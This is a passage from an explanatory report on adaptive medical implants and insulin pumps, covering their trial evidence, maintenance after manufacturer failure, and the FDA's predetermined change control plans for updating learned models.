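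Barbara Campbell's system had already failed years earlier, while she was changing trains in a New York subway station. Its maker was still in business, but she never regained the vision it had given her. After the layoffs, any patient whose equipment broke risked the same loss, with no company to call for help. A failed implant can also complicate an MRI scan, and removing it requires more surgery.

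Section 524B would probably not have helped these patients. It covers humanitarian exemptions, so a company applying with a similar device today would have to submit a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities. But the duties fall on the company that applied, and its plan is little use once the people who were to carry it out have left. The section doesn't name anyone to take over or require the company to set aside money for this. It also deals with security, so it would not require a manufacturer to replace a broken processor or deliver a promised upgrade.

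Second Sight merged with another company in 2022, so it had a legal successor. A willing successor can support implants well, as Abbott did when it fixed St. Jude's after buying the company. The difference was mostly commercial, since Abbott had hundreds of thousands of pacemaker patients and a continuing business in heart devices. Patients can also lose support while the maker is still in business. Medtronic, one of the world's largest device companies, lists no update for some of its implants with the radio-link flaw.

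### Who would maintain a learned model?

A learned model would be harder to take over than ordinary firmware. Besides the source code, the new maintainer would need the training data, the training program, and test data kept separate from the training data. Section 524B requires a bill of materials listing software components but doesn't mention data. Patients may have agreed to share recordings with the original company but not with its successor. If the implant accepts only updates with the maker's digital signature, as a secure one should, the maintainer would also need the signing keys. A bankrupt company could easily lose the keys or sell them to someone who shouldn't have them.

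If the manufacturer closes, what happens next depends on how the model changes. A locked model would be fairly safe at first, but nobody would monitor it for performance drift or be able to retrain it if it got worse. A model that retrained itself inside the implant would keep changing unsupervised. A model that needed the manufacturer's servers to learn would stop learning when they were switched off, even if its latest version performed poorly.

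As a precaution, a device that went, say, 90 days without contact from its maker could stop learning and return to the last version that a person had checked. This would also affect patients who had only unplugged their home monitors, so the checked version would have to be good enough to use for years. Returning to it also wouldn't fix a security flaw.

If an implant's manufacturer fails, someone else has to maintain the device. A hospital might have only three or four patients with a given implant, and a rival company would have little to gain from seeking FDA approval to update someone else's product. The FDA reviews devices but doesn't maintain them. The most practical arrangement is probably to make the original company deposit the code, data and keys with an independent body in advance, along with enough money to hire engineers for the expected life of the last implant sold. US regulators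 already require many mining companies to post a bond for restoring the land. A small company might be unable to afford this, and patients with rare conditions could then lose a device that would have helped them. But without such an arrangement, patients may be left with implants that nobody maintains.

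## What have trials shown about devices that adjust treatment themselves?

Brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease and insulin pumps for type 1 diabetes can now adjust a patient's treatment at home for months. Trials of both give some idea of the benefits and harms. Some of the pumps learn how much insulin the user needs, but the approved brain stimulator follows thresholds that a clinician has set and does not learn.

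### How BrainSense adjusts brain stimulation

Levodopa, the main drug for Parkinson's disease, wears off between doses. Patients can swing between "off" periods, when they are slow and stiff, and periods of dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that too much treatment can cause. A conventional deep brain stimulator delivers the same current throughout these swings, which doctors call continuous stimulation.

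Medtronic's BrainSense Adaptive feature records the combined rhythms of many nerve cells near the electrode, at 8 to 30 cycles a second, through the same leads that deliver the current. These rhythms tend to be strong when the patient is slow and stiff, and to weaken when drugs or stimulation take effect. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) explains that the implant tracks a narrow band around the patient's own strongest rhythm. It raises the current when the signal is above a threshold and lowers it when the signal is below one.

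The feature has two modes. In single-threshold mode, the current takes about a quarter of a second to move between its lower and upper limits. In dual-threshold mode, it takes about two and a half minutes to rise and about five minutes to fall, and it holds steady while the signal is between the two thresholds.

A clinician first sets the limits for the current. These might be 2 milliamps, the least that still controls a patient's symptoms, and 3.5 milliamps, the most the patient can take without troublesome side effects. For dual-threshold mode, the clinician holds the current at 2 milliamps and averages the brain signal over 30 seconds. If the average is 1.8 microvolts, that becomes the upper threshold. At 3.5 milliamps, the signal might average 1.1 microvolts, which becomes the lower threshold. At home, the implant raises the current when the signal goes above the upper threshold and lowers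 it when the signal drops below the lower one, always keeping the current between 2 and 3.5 milliamps.

The device follows a fixed rule and does not learn, but its settings can still go out of date because the brain signal changes with medication and as the disease progresses. Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) say in their review, *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, that clinicians need to reassess the thresholds periodically. Performance can therefore drift, and a person has to notice and correct it.

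The signal can also be wrong, because movement and the heartbeat produce electrical activity that can look like a brain rhythm. BrainSense averages the signal and waits briefly before responding, but Koeglsperger and colleagues consider the protections in today's devices insufficient against movement and outside interference. The limits on the current matter most when the signal is wrong, because a patient whose current is driven to its minimum should still get a dose that a clinician found adequate. In some earlier studies the current could fall to zero, and in at least one of them symptoms sometimes returned.

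Patients can also pause the adaptive mode with a handheld controller, which returns them to a fixed current. If only one side of the brain gives a usable signal, dual-threshold mode can use it to control both sides, while single-threshold mode adjusts that side and leaves the other on a fixed current. The label tells clinicians not to use the adaptive feature in patients with two separate stimulators, because one could react to the other's pulses as if they were a brain signal.

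The FDA approved BrainSense Adaptive on February 20, 2025, as supplement 478 to an application it had first approved in 1997. According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2025), the algorithm was already in the firmware of Medtronic's Percept stimulators but was switched off, so clinics could enable it in people who already had the implant. Medtronic (2025) said it had served more than 40,000 patients worldwide with Percept devices, though not all of them have Parkinson's disease.

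### The ADAPT-PD trial

The trial behind the approval, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 85 people at ten centres in the United States, Canada and Europe. All already had a Percept stimulator and were stable on continuous stimulation. After about a month of measurements on continuous stimulation, clinicians spent up to two months setting up and adjusting the two adaptive modes. Participants who found both modes acceptable used each at home for 30 days, in random order. They could then keep the mode they preferred for about ten more months.

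*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025), the trial report in *JAMA Neurology*, gives the main results, which come from 68 of the participants. Of these, 45 reached the 30-day tests, and about half of the other 23 dropped out because their implants could not pick up a usable signal. Participants kept diaries of their "good time", the hours when their symptoms were under control without troublesome dyskinesia. A mode counted as a success for a participant if it gave them no more than two hours less good time a day than continuous stimulation.

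| Result | Single-threshold mode | Dual-threshold mode |
|---|---|---|
| People who used the mode in the 30-day test | 35 | 40 |
| Success rate | 78.9% | 91.0% |
| Success rate including people who tried the mode during setup and found it unacceptable | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| Average change in good time per day | +0.6 hours | +1.3 hours |
| Average change in "off" time per day | −0.7 hours | −1.6 hours |
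| Preferred the mode to continuous stimulation | 22 of 33 | 28 of 40 |

The standard for success was low, since someone who lost an hour and 50 minutes of good time every day would have met it. The original standard had a margin of one standard deviation, but the FDA found during its review that this made a false positive too likely, and the two-hour margin replaced it after the data were in. The agency therefore treated the results as descriptive and said they could not establish that adaptive stimulation works better than continuous stimulation. Medtronic said in a press release, *Groundbreaking study published in the Journal of the American Medical Association* (2025), that the trial had met its primary endpoint, and did not mention the change.

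The gain of 1.3 hours in dual-threshold mode is large enough to matter to patients, but other factors could explain part of it. Participants all knew when they were on adaptive stimulation, and all had continuous stimulation first. Clinicians also spent up to two months fine-tuning the adaptive modes, while the continuous settings stayed the same. Koeglsperger and colleagues say that reprogramming an ordinary stimulator typically brings gains of about the same size. They also report that good time rose for 22 people and fell for 13 in dual-threshold mode, and rose for 13 and fell for 16 in single-threshold mode.

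After the tests, 44 of the 45 participants chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. This is good evidence that they tolerated it, but going back to continuous stimulation would have meant leaving the study, and the people who disliked both modes had already left. About 45% of patients preferred adaptive stimulation even though their diaries showed less good time with it. They may have valued something the diaries did not record, such as steadier symptoms, or they may have expected the newer treatment to be better.

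Adaptive stimulation did not clearly extend battery life either, which matters because a longer-lasting battery would mean fewer replacement operations. Single-threshold mode delivered about 15% less electrical energy to the brain than continuous stimulation, but the FDA estimates that battery life is slightly shorter in that mode, probably because sensing also uses power.

The FDA summary gives the number of harms that investigators linked to stimulation in each phase, for all 85 participants.

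| Phase | Approximate length | People in phase | Events | Share of people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous stimulation | 1 month | 85 | 4 | 4.7% |
| Setup and adjustment | Up to 2 months | 70 | 75 | 55.7% |
| 30-day tests | 1 or 2 months | 60 | 23 | 28.3% |
| Follow-up | 10 months | 59 | 24 | 28.8% |
| Extended access | Varied | 54 | 29 | 27.8% |

Most of these events were worse Parkinson's symptoms, dyskinesia or tremor, and nearly all of them resolved, usually after reprogramming or a pause. Participants averaged about 0.22 events per month during the 30-day tests, compared with about 0.05 on continuous stimulation. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people watch a new treatment closely and the trial counted complaints that led to reprogramming as harms.

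Serious harms were rare. The *JAMA Neurology* report found no serious device-related events through the ten-month follow-up. The FDA's data cover a longer period and include one person who had two such events, a fall and a spinal fracture, during extended access.

### A smaller trial with a fairer comparison

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Carina Oehrn and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) reports a trial with only four participants, all men, but they did not know which kind of stimulation they were getting. An earlier version, *Personalized chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation outperforms conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2023), describes the method and covers three patients. Specialists first spent 11 to 31 months optimising each patient's continuous stimulation. The patients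 then switched between the two kinds in random blocks of several days, for a total of about a month on each. On adaptive stimulation, all three spent less time with their most bothersome symptom, and two reported better quality of life.

NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes an implant that lowers its current when a chosen brain signal is strong. Researchers used machine learning to find the signal that best predicted each patient's symptoms before programming the implant to respond to it. NIH calls the device "a machine learning system", but it did not learn while treating patients.

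The signal Oehrn and colleagues chose is a faster rhythm than the one BrainSense uses, and it is strong when a patient moves too much rather than too little. Both rhythms weaken during sleep. Patients in the Oehrn study therefore spent about 96% of the night at the higher current, whereas BrainSense tends to lower the current at night. The two devices could treat the same sleeping patient in opposite ways while both working as designed. The NIH summary reports no harm to sleep in the four participants, but the example shows why a signal that tracks symptoms well by day needs separate testing at night.

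A few later reports cover longer or more ordinary use. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025) compared the commercial dual-threshold mode with continuous stimulation in eight patients, who used each for two weeks without blinding. Well-being improved for the group as a whole, but only three patients had a statistically clear individual improvement. Six chose to keep the adaptive mode. The researchers had to deal with interference that made the stimulator adjust wrongly. Parkinson's News Today's *Adaptive DBS consistently eased Parkinson's symptoms in man, 61* describes an encouraging but single case, in which a patient's adaptive settings worked for a long period without changes.

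### Insulin pumps that learn how much the user needs

Beta Bionics' iLet pump comes closer to learning. It reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and adjusts the insulin dose. The user enters only a body weight to start, and the pump works out the rest from how much insulin that person needs. At meals, the user enters whether the amount of carbohydrate is usual, more than usual or less. If the pump gives 4 units for a usual breakfast and then has to add 2 more over the next few hours, it will give a larger dose at the next usual breakfast.

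The iLet's method for updating doses stays the same, so the device belongs with the controllers that adjust to a patient within limits the maker has chosen. Users and doctors can choose among three glucose targets but can't set the doses. This makes the pump easy to use, but a doctor who thinks it has learned the wrong dose has few ways to correct it.

If the glucose sensor stops working, the iLet can continue for a while using its learned background dose and fingerstick readings that the user enters. A blocked tube is harder to handle because the sensor still works. As glucose rises, the iLet increases the dose, but the insulin doesn't reach the user, and the device could in principle overestimate how much they need.

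In the pivotal trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, researchers randomly assigned 219 people aged 6 to 79 to the iLet and 107 to their usual care for 13 weeks. The main measure was HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months. It fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care, an adjusted difference of 0.5 percentage points. iLet users also spent about 2.6 more hours a day with their glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The FDA cleared the pump in May 2023.

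Very low glucose was about equally common in the two groups. Severe hypoglycaemia, which requires another person's help, occurred 17.7 times per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 times with usual care. In groups of this size, those rates mean about ten events with the iLet and three with usual care. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial could not rule out that the iLet causes more severe hypoglycaemia.

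Afterwards, 90 people from the usual-care group switched to the iLet for 13 weeks. Their glucose control improved without more hypoglycaemia, according to *Review wetenschappelijk congres American Diabetes Association*, a Dutch conference report, but this extension had no comparison group. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Efficacy and Safety of iLet Bionic Pancreas*, also found a clear benefit at 13 weeks. It reports a difference in HbA1c of 0.50 standard deviations, which matches the trial's 0.5 percentage points only by coincidence.

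The Omnipod 5 also adapts to its user, but it learns less and updates less often.

| | iLet | Omnipod 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting information | Body weight | Insulin settings from a clinician |
| What it learns | Background, correction and meal doses | Total daily insulin need, which sets the background dose |
| When it updates | Throughout use | When the user changes the pump, at least every three days |
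| What people can set | One of three glucose targets | A glucose target from 110 to 150 mg/dL, and meal settings |
| If the sensor signal is lost | Learned background dose, plus fingerstick readings | The lower of the learned and clinician-set background doses |
| Main US trial | Randomised, 326 people, 13 weeks | No control group, 240 people, 13 weeks |
| Change in HbA1c | 0.5 points lower than usual care | Down 0.7 points in children and 0.4 in adults |

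The two HbA1c results are not directly comparable. People who join a trial often pay more attention to their diabetes, and only the iLet trial had a control group to show how much of the improvement came from this. The Omnipod 5 responds more cautiously than the iLet to a lost sensor signal. If it has learned too high a dose, the clinician's setting still limits the dose until the signal returns.

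### Models that run outside the implant

A manufacturer can also keep the learned model out of the body. Medtronic's LINQ II is a small monitor implanted under the skin of the chest that records abnormal heart rhythms. It flags suspicious episodes with a fixed algorithm and sends them to Medtronic's servers, where a neural network called AccuRhythm filters out false alarms for long pauses between heartbeats and for atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes.

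By the time the FDA cleared Medtronic's AccuRhythm filter in 2021, the company's tests had shown that it removed about three-quarters of the false alerts for atrial fibrillation and kept more than 99% of the true ones. If a clinic got 1,000 alerts and only 100 were real, the filter would leave about 234 false alerts and 99 real ones, raising the share of real alerts from 10% to about 30%.

Medtronic can replace this model without changing the implant or calling patients in. It can also test a new version on stored recordings first, since the model's decisions don't affect the heartbeat. The model is locked between releases. But a bad version would affect every connected patient at once, and the model can't find an episode that the implant failed to flag. If the patient's home monitor loses its connection, no alerts arrive. These risks are more acceptable for a monitor than for a defibrillator,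 which must deliver treatment without waiting for a server.

Some experimental brain-computer interfaces go further and retrain their models during use. Electrodes in the brain record nerve signals, and a program called a decoder turns them into text or cursor movements. The decoder usually runs on a computer outside the body. The signals change from day to day as electrodes shift slightly and nerve cells change their activity, so a decoder that is never updated gradually becomes less accurate.

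In a 2024 study, a team at the University of California, Davis implanted 256 electrodes in a man who had lost clear speech to amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. A decoder, retrained on his earlier sentences, turned his attempts to speak into text with about 97.5% of words correct over more than eight months. A Stanford team had already automated retraining for a man who imagined writing by hand. A language model corrected the decoded text, and the software retrained the decoder on the assumption that the corrected text was what he had meant. Accuracy stayed at about 94% for 403 days.

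The Stanford system learns continuously, so it could reinforce its own mistakes if the language model kept "correcting" an unusual name to a common word. However, the user sees the mistake on the screen at once, and a wrong word is rarely dangerous. Someone with a defibrillator might not discover that it had adapted incorrectly until it failed to stop a lethal rhythm.

At the end of 2025, implants that let paralysed people speak or use a computer were still investigational in the United States. Companies such as Neuralink and Synchron were testing theirs with the FDA's permission. The FDA had cleared a related product, Precision Neuroscience's electrode array, but only for up to 30 days of use. Medtronic's BrainSense Adaptive has been on the US market since February 2025. Medtronic uses a broad definition when it calls this the largest commercial launch of brain-computer interface technology,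 because the device has no decoder that learns.

### Later versions, rare harms and other patients

How far a trial's results apply to later versions of a device depends on what changes. Everyone in ADAPT-PD had the Percept PC stimulator, but the FDA also approved the adaptive feature for the rechargeable Percept RC. That seems reasonable because the rule for adjusting the current is the same. If Medtronic replaced the thresholds with a learned model, the trial would provide little evidence of how well that model chose a level within the clinician's limits.

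By the end of the iLet trial, the 219 pumps had learned different doses, so the trial tested the learning procedure rather than any one set of doses. The result should also apply to doses that future pumps learn, as long as the procedure stays the same and the users are similar. But a 13-week trial can't show whether the procedure will keep up with a child's changing insulin needs during puberty. The brain-computer interface studies lasted longer but had one participant each, so they show that retraining can work but not how often it fails.

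Trials this small mostly cannot detect rare harms. If adaptive stimulation seriously injured one user in 1,000 each year, a year-long trial of 60 people would have a 94% chance of recording no cases, yet there would be about 40 cases a year among 40,000 users. Even fairly common harms can be hard to measure. If the true rates of severe hypoglycaemia matched those in the iLet trial, a 13-week trial would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between groups.

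The participants in ADAPT-PD were also unusually good candidates. They were 62 years old on average, responded well to continuous stimulation and had mostly mild or moderate symptoms. The trial excluded people with pacemakers or marked depression. The FDA found the feature reasonably safe and effective for "carefully selected" patients, but said it was unclear which characteristics doctors should select for. Koeglsperger and colleagues advise checking that the patient has a stable brain signal and waiting at least a month after surgery, because the operation can suppress that signal.

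Participants also had far more access to specialists than most patients do. Clinicians saw them 183 times for stimulation-related problems, and 132 of those visits were unscheduled. The FDA says prompt access to such visits is crucial, since more than half of the participants had problems during setup. A patient who lives hours from a specialist might have to pause the adaptive mode and wait weeks for an appointment.

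## How can a regulator approve changes before they are made?

The FDA ordinarily reviews changes to a life-critical device one at a time, so a company that retrained an insulin-dosing model every year would probably need a new application every year. The company can instead submit a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and which results will count as a pass. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes later without applying again.

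### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA introduced the idea of approving changes in advance in an April 2019 discussion paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, the paper dealt with software that is itself a medical device, such as a program that analyses scans.

Since December 29, 2022, section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed the FDA to approve or clear a plan for changes to a device in advance. The maker then does not need a PMA supplement or a new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with the plan. The device must keep its intended use, and a device on the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to the older device in its application. The FDA can require instructions for using the device safely as it changes, performance standards for the changes, and notice to users if the device stops working as intended.

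Section 515C covers every type of device, with or without AI, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar for manufacturers. A pacemaker company could therefore propose a plan for adjusting a rule that doesn't use AI. The FDA's draft guidance, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), offers advice on such plans, but officials said at the webinar that companies did not have to wait for a final version.

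The FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it on August 18, 2025 (the date given by the law firm Knobbe Martens). The reissue seems to have changed little of substance. The newsletter *RA/QA News Roll* (The FDA Group, 2025) reported that the agency had removed references to Biden-era AI policy. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August text and describes the same three-part plan and steps for using it. The guidance is not binding, and makers are not required to have a plan.

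### What goes into a plan

The maker starts with a description of modifications, which lists each change it intends to make. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data to improve its performance, accepting the same kind of signal from a different sensor, and improving results for a particular group within the population the device already serves. "Retrain the dosing model once a year on data from the same glucose sensor" might be specific enough, but "improve the algorithm" would be too vague. The maker also states how often it will make changes, whether people or software will carry them out, and whether every device will get the same changes.

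The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update. The maker should keep the test data away from its developers. If it plans to reuse the test data, it should explain how it will stop the developers from learning too much about the data.

The plan should also require each new version to be compared with both the original device and the last modified version. This prevents a slow decline that the maker and the FDA might otherwise overlook. Suppose a plan allowed each version of a rhythm detector to miss one percentage point more dangerous episodes than the version before. Ten updates could raise the miss rate by ten points even though each one passed its test. If every version also had to stay within one point of the original, the total increase could not exceed one point.

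When software controls hardware, the tests have to cover the hardware too. A larger model might detect rhythms better but drain an implant's battery sooner.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. For example, a retrained insulin model might give slightly larger doses, and a newly compatible sensor might read slightly high. A patient might be safe with either change but have dangerously low glucose with both. The maker has to show how the tests in the protocol would detect such problems.

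A maker can include a plan in an original application or add one to a device already on sale, for instance through a 180-day supplement. If the maker can't resolve the agency's objections to the plan, it can withdraw the plan and still get the device authorised.

Under a plan, the manufacturer, rather than the FDA, checks each update, so much depends on how well the company follows its own procedures. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA application if the company's manufacturing controls break the quality rules. On the 510(k) route, which some insulin controllers take, the FDA can withhold clearance over such failures only if they are likely enough to present a serious risk to health. St. Jude released a security fix before confirming that its tests were complete. A company that worked this way could write a good plan and then fail to follow it.

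### Deciding whether a change is covered

Before releasing an update, the maker checks whether the change is on the plan's list and whether the maker followed the protocol, including meeting the pass criteria. If so, the maker records its reasoning and releases the update. If the change is not on the list, the ordinary rules apply, under which only some changes need an application. If the change is on the list but the maker departed from the protocol, the change will probably need a new application, because plans are only for changes that would generally have needed one anyway.

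The FDA illustrates this with hypothetical software that recommends ventilator settings to a clinician. The maker plans to retrain the model for patients with a particular condition at particular hospitals. If it follows the protocol, and patients' outcomes and adverse events meet the criteria, it can release the new version at those hospitals. But if it has to judge the model's recommendations against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol, it needs a new application, even though the retraining itself is one of the listed changes.

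In another of the agency's examples, a company retrains software that warns of instability in intensive-care patients and finds that the new model can also predict instability before it begins. The company can't advertise this ability under its plan, because the tests in the protocol only measured how well the model detects instability that has already started.

A device that departs from its authorised plan would generally count as "adulterated" and "misbranded". That makes it illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or go to court.

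A plan helps only with changes that the maker foresaw. Boston Scientific might in principle have planned to adjust the battery test in its ACCOLADE pacemakers within a tested range, but it could hardly have planned for its update failing to shut off the radio link completely. A plan also saves less time for an implant than for a cloud service. It removes the FDA's review of each update, but the patient must still visit a clinic and take the small risk of installing new firmware.

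### Which version other companies must match

If a company seeking 510(k) clearance compares its product with a device that has changed under a plan, section 515C requires it to use the version that the FDA authorised, before any of those changes. This is probably because FDA reviewers saw the test results for that version, while only the maker checked the later ones. Without this rule, a version that no reviewer had examined could become the standard for other companies' products.

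The rule can also set the standard too low. Suppose the FDA clears a detector that finds 90% of dangerous episodes, and its maker raises this to 95% under a plan. A rival whose detector finds 90% could still claim to be as good as the version the FDA cleared, although patients can already get a better one. The updated version can be used as the comparison once its maker submits it for a new 510(k) review and the FDA clears it.

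### Automatic changes, personal changes and implants

The FDA's guidance covers continuous learning, and the agency says it will consider plans for automatic changes. It acknowledges that such changes are more complex to assess and suggests that makers limit how far the software can alter the model. It also allows changes that differ between hospitals or individual patients if the maker describes the conditions that would justify them. Brown and Szewczyk report that the August 2025 text still covers automatic and local changes.

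The FDA does not say in the 2024 text which boundaries would be enough for a device that treats people. None of the text's six examples involves a device that retrains itself or delivers treatment without human involvement. The ventilator software comes closest to a life-critical device, but a clinician decides whether to use its recommendations.

A device that retrained itself would have to run the protocol's tests on its own and reject any version that failed. If the model were tailored to one patient, some of the test data would have to come from that patient. But a patient who has had no dangerous heart rhythm since receiving a defibrillator can't supply a recording of one. The device could carry recordings from other people instead, but testing on these would show only that the new model still works for those people.

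Frequent updates also complicate labelling. The FDA expects a device's instructions to describe the version the user has, and new versions of many devices need a new identification number. An implant that retrained every night would go through 365 versions a year, so the maker and the FDA would have to agree on what counts as a version.

For implants, the FDA mostly advises makers to talk to it early. It says in the December 2024 text that this could be especially helpful for "high-risk, life-sustaining, life-supporting, or implantable devices". Brown and Szewczyk, summarising the 2025 text, recommend early consultation for higher-risk devices and for automatic or local changes. The 2024 text does not exclude implants from having a plan, but a meeting with the agency does not authorise one.

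At the FDA webinar, a participant asked whether a plan could cover adding AI to a device whose algorithms don't use it. MiRa Jacobs, who heads a digital health policy division at the agency, said it would depend on the device. Her colleague Nicholas Petrick thought it would be "a little bit problematic", because the studies needed for the AI might differ greatly from those done for the original software. So Medtronic would probably struggle to use a plan to replace the fixed thresholds in its BrainSense stimulator with a learned model.

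Another participant asked whether clinical studies carried out under a plan would need an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to test a significant-risk device on people. Aneesh Deoras, who oversees a team reviewing cardiac devices, said it would depend on the case, but he thought a change that needed one would probably be too significant for a plan. His answer was informal, but it suggests that a plan may not be able to cover the changes to closed-loop devices that most need testing on patients.

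### An illustration: a plan for retraining an insulin model

The plan below is hypothetical, and the FDA has not endorsed its numbers. It is for the imaginary insulin pump from the discussion of dose limits, which has a learned dosing model and a separate limiter.

| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Once a year, engineers may retrain the dosing model, keeping its size and inputs the same |
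| Fixed dose limits | The limiter allows extra insulin only at 180 mg/dL or above, and never more than 2 units active at once |
| Users | Adults with type 1 diabetes, as in the original clearance |
| Test data | Records from 1,000 adults at five clinics that supplied no training data, with a new set each year |
| Pass criterion for harm | Time below 54 mg/dL is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the original model's |
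| Pass criterion for benefit | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL is at least 1 percentage point above that of the model in use |
| Attempts | Two candidate models a year, with all results recorded |
| Release | 2,000 users for 28 days, then everyone else |
| Notice to users | A message on the pump and a letter before the update, explaining what may feel different, with the option to decline |
| Failure before release | The pumps keep the model they have |
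| Failure after release | The maker stops the release, restores the previous model, tells users and investigates |

Old records can't show the effect of doses that weren't given, so the maker uses each of the 1,000 records to build a simulated patient, and runs the original model, the model in use and the new model on all the simulated patients. If the simulated patients respond to insulin differently from real ones, a dangerous model could still pass. The FDA would have to be satisfied with the simulator before authorising the plan.

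For both criteria, the whole 95% confidence interval must be on the right side of the limit. Suppose the simulated patients spend an average of 0.30% of their time below 54 mg/dL with the original model and 0.34% with the new one, a difference of 0.04 percentage points. If this difference has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across patients, the standard error is 0.8/√1,000, or about 0.025. The top of the interval is then 0.04 + 1.96 × 0.025, or about 0.09 points, so the new model just passes.

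With only 200 patients, the standard error would be about 0.057 and the top of the interval about 0.15. The same model would then fail, because the limit is 0.1 percentage points, or about a minute and a half a day. This gives the company a reason to collect enough data. An average can hide worse results in a small group, so a real plan would also need criteria for groups such as older adults.

The limit on attempts makes the company less likely to pass by luck. A model that really adds exactly 0.1 points has about a 2.5% chance of passing. If the company tried ten such models, each on fresh data, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%. With two attempts it is about 5%. The FDA would let a maker repeat a failed test if an investigation showed that the failure had a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This exception is reasonable, but a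 company could misuse it, so the record of failures needs to be complete.

Tests alone are not enough to verify the dose limits. If the limiter blocked every excessive dose in a million tests, the standard rule for zero events would put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. A pump that makes 288 decisions a day makes about 105,000 a year, so even this rate would allow a failure roughly once every three years for each user. The maker therefore also has to confirm that the limiter's code is identical to the code the FDA reviewed, and repeat the checks that the new model can't delay or bypass the limiter.

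The limited release could catch a problem that the simulation missed. Suppose users of the old model had 10 severe episodes of low glucose per 100 person-years. At that rate, 2,000 users would have about 15 episodes in 28 days. If the plan required the maker to stop the release at 24 episodes, the maker would have about a 2% chance of stopping a model that was no worse than the old one, and about a 91% chance of stopping one that doubled the rate. With 500 users and a limit of nine episodes, the chance of stopping a model that doubled the rate would be only about 36%. These figures optimistically assume that users report every episode promptly.

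The company would need to submit a new application to let the limiter allow 3 units, to include teenagers or to add heart rate as an input. It would also need to submit one if it missed the criterion for harm and wanted to change it from 0.1 to 0.2.

Restoring the old model is fairly easy in a pump outside the body. If an implant's model could be changed only at a clinic, the maker would have to call patients in to restore the old one. The maker's plan for such an implant should probably require a slower release, with a longer wait between the first group of patients and everyone else.

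### How many devices have a plan

Few makers have used the scheme so far. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) dates the first plan to the third quarter of 2023.

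The researchers also checked what the public could find out about each plan.

| Information reported publicly | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of changes | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| How users will be notified | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

For about a quarter of the plans, a doctor choosing a device could not find out from the public record how the company would announce changes. The plans themselves may still have been complete, since the FDA lets companies withhold trade secrets. Among devices with a published notification plan, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% contacted users directly and 18% used release notes. Just over half used more than one method. Revised instructions may be enough for a hospital's imaging department, but they are poor notice for someone with an implant, who is unlikely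 to reread the manual.

Dabek and colleagues call the low use of plans a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and suspect there are unidentified barriers. But many companies may not need a plan, either because they rarely retrain their models or because they make only changes that require no application. The final guidance appeared almost two years into the three-year study, so more recent figures might be higher.

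The study counted plans rather than the updates manufacturers released under them, so it can't show whether patients got better devices sooner. It also provides little evidence about implants, because most of the 43 plans probably cover imaging software, as do most entries on the FDA's list of AI devices.

### Should a model be locked?

A regulator that has found a model safe can authorise only that version or let the model learn and change. Soon after the 2019 discussion paper, Babic, Gerke and colleagues examined this choice, which they called the "update problem", in *Algorithms on regulatory lockdown in medicine* (*Science*, 2019). They argued that regulators should focus less on advance plans for changing an algorithm and more on continuous monitoring. They thought a model should be judged by whether it is reliable on new data and treats similar patients similarly. A locked model can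 fail on both counts, for example when its patient population changes.

A serious criticism of change control plans is that a company writes its plan before it knows how patients, sensors or medical practice will change, so its tests may be out of date by the time it retrains the model. Monitoring can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

Monitoring a device in use detects harm only after it has begun. If a defibrillator gets worse at recognising a lethal rhythm, the first sign may be a patient's death. Life-critical devices therefore need good tests before each change as well as monitoring afterwards. The FDA asks for both, and the modification protocol should include a plan for monitoring the device's performance in use.

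Monitoring every AI device closely would also be expensive. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025) proposes concentrating monitoring on devices whose output is unpredictable and could cause meaningful harm, and relying on existing safety processes for the rest. A learned insulin controller would qualify for close monitoring, but a program that only measures an organ on a scan might not.

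A good argument for locking is that patients who share one version also share its safety record. Suppose 10,000 people use the same model for a year, and it has a fault that causes harm once every 1,000 patient-years. The maker can expect about ten cases, enough to notice a pattern. If the maker releases a new version every month, each version accumulates only about 833 patient-years, so a fault in just one version would cause about one case, which would look like an accident. There may be no pattern to find if every patient has a different model.

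The main objection to locking a model is that its faults remain. Suppose 100,000 people have a defibrillator and 5% of them have a dangerous episode each year. If the detector misses one episode in 500, it misses ten a year. If a retrained model would miss only one in 1,000, delaying it for six months of FDA review would result in two or three more missed episodes, some of them probably fatal.

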